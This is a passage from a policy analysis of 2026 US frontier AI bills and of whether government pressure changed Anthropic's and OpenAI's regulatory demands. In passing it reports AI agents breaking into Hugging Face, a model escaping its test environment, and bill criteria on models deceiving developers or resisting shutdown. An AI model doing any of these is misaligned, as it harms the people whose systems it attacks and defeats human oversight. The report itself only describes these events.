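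The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Casar wants a permanent ban rather than a slowdown, and he regards the developers' proposals for better testing as too weak.

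The ban's scope depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Current models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models already in use. If a model had to meet them all, developers could argue that no model yet qualifies, and the pause on advanced development would be the part of the bill with immediate effect.

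Other Democrats have proposals between these two positions. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Ted Lieu wants to require a technical means of shutting a model down, as California's vetoed 2024 bill would have done. He would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. That power could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which reserves emergency action to the Commerce Secretary. Senator Mark Warner proposes a process for testing and verifying models, led by the government's standards institute.

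Some members prefer lawsuits to licensing. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable when the agents hack someone, and Trahan has a similar one. Both bills would help victims recover damages after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone had audited the developer.

### Traces of the dispute in the texts

Only some of the links between the political dispute and these bills are documented. The clearest is through California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The July bill keeps much of this language. Like SB 53, it counts a model deceiving its developer outside a test as a critical safety incident. Anthropic's framework includes the same item, but the shared source is enough to explain this without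 any direct influence from Anthropic on the House text.

The exchange of preemption for duties is also well documented. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in place of state laws. After it failed, he needed a Democrat's support and had to offer something in return.

Two sponsors were reacting to what AI models had done rather than to the government's treatment of the models' developers. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Erin Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

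The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely reason the emergency powers were added to the bill. The powers were absent on 4 June but filled 17 pages by 22 July, and the restrictions came between those dates. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wanted a fair and defined procedure instead. Bullock argued that the Fable episode made legislation urgent. The bill also bars the president from restricting models in any other way, which closely fits the events of June. The escape that Houchin mentioned came too late to have inspired such a long section. But none of the sponsors mentioned the export controls when they introduced the bill, so this remains an inference.

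Two other similarities are weaker. OpenAI published its plan for "reverse federalism" two days before the June draft, which had a section on what Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the "federalization" of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months by then, so OpenAI's document cannot have been the source, though the company may have known what was coming. IAPP's *A view from DC* called it "probably not a coincidence" that the draft followed the passage of Illinois's bill, but this is a commentator's guess about timing.

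The June draft also ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression. The study was about what models and platforms let people say, so it would not have covered a company punished for its own opinions, even though it sounds like a response to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The July bill dropped the study.

### The votes needed

H.R. 9925 has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. In January, Democrats will be able to pass a new version in the House without Republican votes. Their own committee chairs may slow it down, because some are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work, Lau and colleagues report.

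Passage will be harder in the Senate, where ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes. Democrats will have 56, so they need four Republicans. Hawley is an obvious candidate, and Cruz and Thune have put their names to a draft on catastrophic risk. But Trahan's change to preemption makes these votes harder to win. Obernolte accepted audits in exchange for federal control over state rules, and Trahan's floor removes most of that control. Keeping the July version of section 9(b) would please more Republicans but lose some Democrats, and each Democratic senator lost would mean finding another Republican vote.

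Republicans tried to avoid the 60-vote rule by putting the moratorium in a budget bill. Democrats almost certainly could not do the same with a duty to publish risk reports, because Senate rules restrict such bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue.

Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. An override is unlikely for a bill Trump has attacked, but less so for one he has merely declined to support.

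The White House has said little about the individual bills. When the June draft appeared, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that officials were sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. No public White House position has been reported on the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline, the plan by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, the Senate Commerce Committee's work, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill or the Sanders and Casar ban.

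The White House's general statements leave its position on the House bill unclear. Its March framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the July text partly offers by overriding the states. But in February the White House had called Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable", and that bill used the same 10^26 threshold as the House bill and imposed similar duties. Officials may have objected to the duties themselves, in which case they would dislike every version of the House bill. Or they may have objected only to a state imposing them, in which case they might accept the July text but would not accept the November outline.

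Sponsors could make a veto harder by attaching their text to a bill that the president needs. Lawmakers are already trying this with limits on chip exports to China, which they want to add to the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support the attempt.

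## Has government pressure changed what developers ask for?

Anthropic kept asking for binding rules despite government pressure. It asked for much more in November 2026 than in July 2025, although in between officials had attacked it, blacklisted it and forced two of its models offline. OpenAI moved in the same direction without a comparable fight with the government. More capable models and real incidents explain most of these changes. Pressure probably explains two narrower ones. Anthropic began to ask for limits on officials as well as on developers, and it became more careful in how it spoke about the administration.

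### What the companies wanted in 2025

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for an arrangement that would place no new duties on developers. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's policy chief, proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and federal agencies would offer secure sites for testing. In return, these companies would be exempt from state rules on frontier model security, such as those in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and would find it easier to win government contracts. Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

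Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on 7 July, proposed a light law. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they followed it and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal did not include outside evaluators or a power to block a release. Anthropic thought that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models go out of date within months.

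Anthropic suggested, as examples, that the law's threshold might be about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. By June 2026 it had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue might have had duties under the first proposal but none under the second, unless it spent heavily on research. Anthropic was now asking for heavier duties on fewer companies, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of burdening small competitors.

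Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, The Decoder reports, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

### How the positions moved

| Date | Change of position | Nearest government action | Nearest incident or commercial event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic backs SB 53 | AI Action Plan, July | Funding round values Anthropic at $183 billion, early September |
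| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | Hegseth's ultimatum, the same day | OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 27 February |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI asks for compulsory testing | Trump's order on voluntary review, the same day | Concern over models that find software flaws, spring |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic asks for independent evaluators and a power to block releases | Trump's order, 2 June; export controls, 12 June | Confidential draft prospectus, 1 June; release of Fable 5, 9 June |
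| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Secret framework for reviewing models, August | Hugging Face intrusion, July |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | Trump's rejection, 14 September | Coxon's resignation, days earlier |
| 15 September 2026 | Altman argues that companies can pace themselves without regulation | Trump's rejection, 14 September | Amodei's essay, 12 September |
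| 16 October 2026 | Anthropic confirms a draft bill with a high bar for suspending models | Voluntary accord, 29 September | Public prospectus, 26 October |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei proposes limits on pace and a power to stop training; OpenAI proposes flexible limits | Trump's praise of Amodei, by 20 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading, 19 November |

So much happened in 2026 that almost any change of position will fall close to some event. The dates are therefore more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. For example, both June proposals came before the export controls, so the controls cannot have prompted them.

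The dates also weaken a purely commercial explanation. On 1 June, nine days before it published its framework, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share sale. A company about to sell shares might have avoided controversy until the sale was over. Amodei published his most demanding proposals after trading began, but he had already called for slower development in September, before the sale.

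### Did the attacks make companies quieter?

Anthropic has continued to seek AI regulation under government pressure. Sacks blamed it in October 2025 for a frenzy of state regulation. By Amodei's account, it went on to help pass frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, and Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) quotes him listing both among the company's achievements. Three months after the Pentagon ban, Anthropic asked Congress to create a power to block AI models. In July, within weeks of the export controls, it gave another $20 million to the advocacy group Public First Action.

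In its reply to Hegseth, Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It did not give way on legislation either.

Altman is more likely to have softened his position under pressure. A day after Trump dismissed the need for rules, Altman said that companies could manage without regulation, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with the president. But OpenAI has other reasons to prefer setting its own pace, and any retreat was brief, since Altman proposed limits on superintelligence 11 weeks later.

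Pressure had a clearer effect on how Anthropic expressed itself. Six days after Amodei wrote his internal memo about the Pentagon's motives, he apologised for its tone in a statement from Anthropic and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not withdraw the company's limits on military use.

Anthropic's choice of representatives in Washington may also reflect the conflict. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*, summarising a September 2025 Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Sacks took the company's hiring of three former Biden officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda. Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. In the summer of 2026, Tom Brown, whose job was technical, became the company's main envoy.

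Brown's role suggests that Anthropic wanted a less political representative. The company also had a practical reason to send him, because officials were asking for technical changes to Fable 5. Anthropic kept asking for legislation while he held the role.

Fudan University's analysts argue that Amodei went further to accommodate the government in his June essay, emphasising export controls and an alliance of democracies to repair relations with Trump. They also point out that he proposed to ban fully autonomous weapons only for "domestic use", although such weapons are also dangerous abroad.

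This reading is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic had already refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies before its dispute with the Pentagon. In the contract talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is compatible with permanently banning only domestic use.

Semafor observed in June that most of the fights had also strengthened Anthropic's reputation for safety among the engineers it was trying to recruit. Public attacks meant to silence a developer may therefore help it hire. The export controls, however, did real damage because they took a product off the market just as the company was preparing to sell shares.

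### Rules as protection from officials

Government pressure might also make companies want more law. A developer that has lost its newest model in an afternoon has good reason to prefer a statute that requires evidence, a hearing and a judge. Constantin reports that the executives who complained to Politico in June about Trump's ad hoc measures also said they now wanted formal rules. This is direct testimony that government action changed what some companies wanted, though it came after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their plans.

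If self-protection were the main motive, companies would ask for rules that leave officials little discretion. Anthropic's proposals fit this prediction well until October. In July 2025 it had said nothing about officials abusing their powers. After the Pentagon ban it asked for equal treatment of developers, and after the export controls it wanted a judge to decide on suspensions.

Amodei's November principles would give regulators wide powers over training and internal use as well as releases. A company concerned mainly with restraining officials would be unlikely to offer them so much discretion.

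Even before the government acted against it, Anthropic also had a reason to want early legislation. In October 2025 Clark said he hoped to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had harmed nuclear power, according to The Decoder. On this view, an early, modest law protects the industry from a harsh one passed in a panic. Clark was worried about how voters and Congress would react to a disaster, not about how Trump's officials would use their existing powers.

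### Capabilities and incidents

If the technology itself drove the change instead, companies that the government had not punished should have changed their demands too, and the new demands should match new dangers. Both happened. OpenAI had just won a Pentagon contract at Anthropic's expense, yet by June it had moved from favouring voluntary cooperation to favouring compulsory tests. Hassabis of Google DeepMind also proposed eventually making tests compulsory.

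The content of the demands followed the technology fairly closely. In 2025 Anthropic proposed that developers disclose how they handled weapons risks and models that act against their developers' intentions. By June 2026, when models could find serious software flaws, it also wanted tests for offensive hacking. The rules Amodei proposed in November for internal use and waiting periods directly address the two dangers he had cited in September.

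Amodei himself writes that Anthropic's basic strategy "remains the same today, but now everything is happening faster". He still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies must slow down enough to steer. An executive is unlikely to say that political attacks changed his mind, so his account needs other evidence to support it. After Sacks's first attack, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is a journalist's assessment, but Amodei had been working on AI risks since 2016, long before Trump had a policy on frontier models to oppose.

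The October draft is the main exception. In it, Anthropic set a higher bar for stopping a model than it had in June, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Anthropic may have done this to restrain officials or to win Republican votes for the bill.

Safety advocates also attacked the draft in the six weeks before the November essay, and Anthropic then said it would revise it. Their criticism is a better-documented cause of a change in Anthropic's legislative position than anything the administration did. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same period, which made Congress more likely to listen to stronger proposals.

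### The pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened one of its own safety commitments even as its demands became stricter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

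Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, but he was demanding freedom to use Claude, not faster development, and Anthropic can hardly have rewritten the policy in response to a meeting held that day. The talks had been tense since December, so the dates don't rule out earlier influence. However, the new condition is about competitors, and competition is enough to explain it.

The revision also supports an argument Anthropic had made seven months earlier, in its 2025 proposal. Anthropic wanted a law partly because companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful, and it then withdrew a voluntary promise itself. A company that will not stop alone because others would overtake it has a reason to want a rule that makes everyone stop. Sacks could fairly reply that Anthropic had just abandoned the restraint it was asking the government to impose.

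### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks they face, and Anthropic's description took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX's.

Anthropic told investors that its views on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It did not name Trump. It said it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and expected to continue doing so.

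EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) lists the consequences Anthropic thought possible, including selective investigations, new licensing requirements, worse treatment in government contracts or security clearances, and immigration measures against its staff. Anthropic described no case of an employee losing a visa. Lawyers have a reason to list even remote risks, because investors may sue over one the company left out. The list is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took retaliation seriously, but not that officials planned any of these measures.

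Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus in early October, before it was published. Its report, carried by Mint as *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, shows how Anthropic separated direct losses from indirect ones. Government agencies provided less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Even the Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, would have provided at most about 0.15 per cent of revenue at the summer's annual rate of $65 billion.

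The indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February ban and designation, and said that restrictions like those of June could return. It said such measures might damage its reputation with customers, partners and employees even if they were later lifted. For instance, even a bank that doesn't agree with the Pentagon might avoid Claude because it fears another order could switch off the newest model.

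Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with any company's model could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. This is consistent with its request for legislation, because it could comply with the audits it has proposed at a modest cost, whereas an emergency ban passed after another company's accident could stop its sales. Clark had expressed the same worry a year earlier.

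### Small firms, researchers and evaluators

Anthropic could keep speaking because it depends little on government contracts. A start-up that earns 60 per cent of its revenue from federal agencies could not survive the same treatment, and neither could an evaluator that needed official approval to work. In Judge Lin's court, the government conceded that its measures would be expected to deter people from speaking, but the concession did not address whether anyone had stayed silent.

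In October 2025, Clark found it "very bizarre" that other developers were not stating their disagreements with the administration as Anthropic did, The Decoder reports. Fear could explain their silence, but some companies agreed with Trump about regulation, and OpenAI had asked for federal preemption before Sacks's attacks began.

Some critics of the administration have spoken only anonymously, such as the Axios source who mentioned its "good graces". This is only weak evidence of fear, because sources in Washington often ask for anonymity and employers often forbid staff to speak to reporters.

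Others spoke openly, including Alex Stamos and the cybersecurity executives who signed the letter about the June export controls. But people with established reputations are best able to take that risk. When a researcher decides not to publish a finding, or a small company decides not to support a bill, there is usually no public record, so the openness of prominent critics is poor evidence of whether others feel free to speak.
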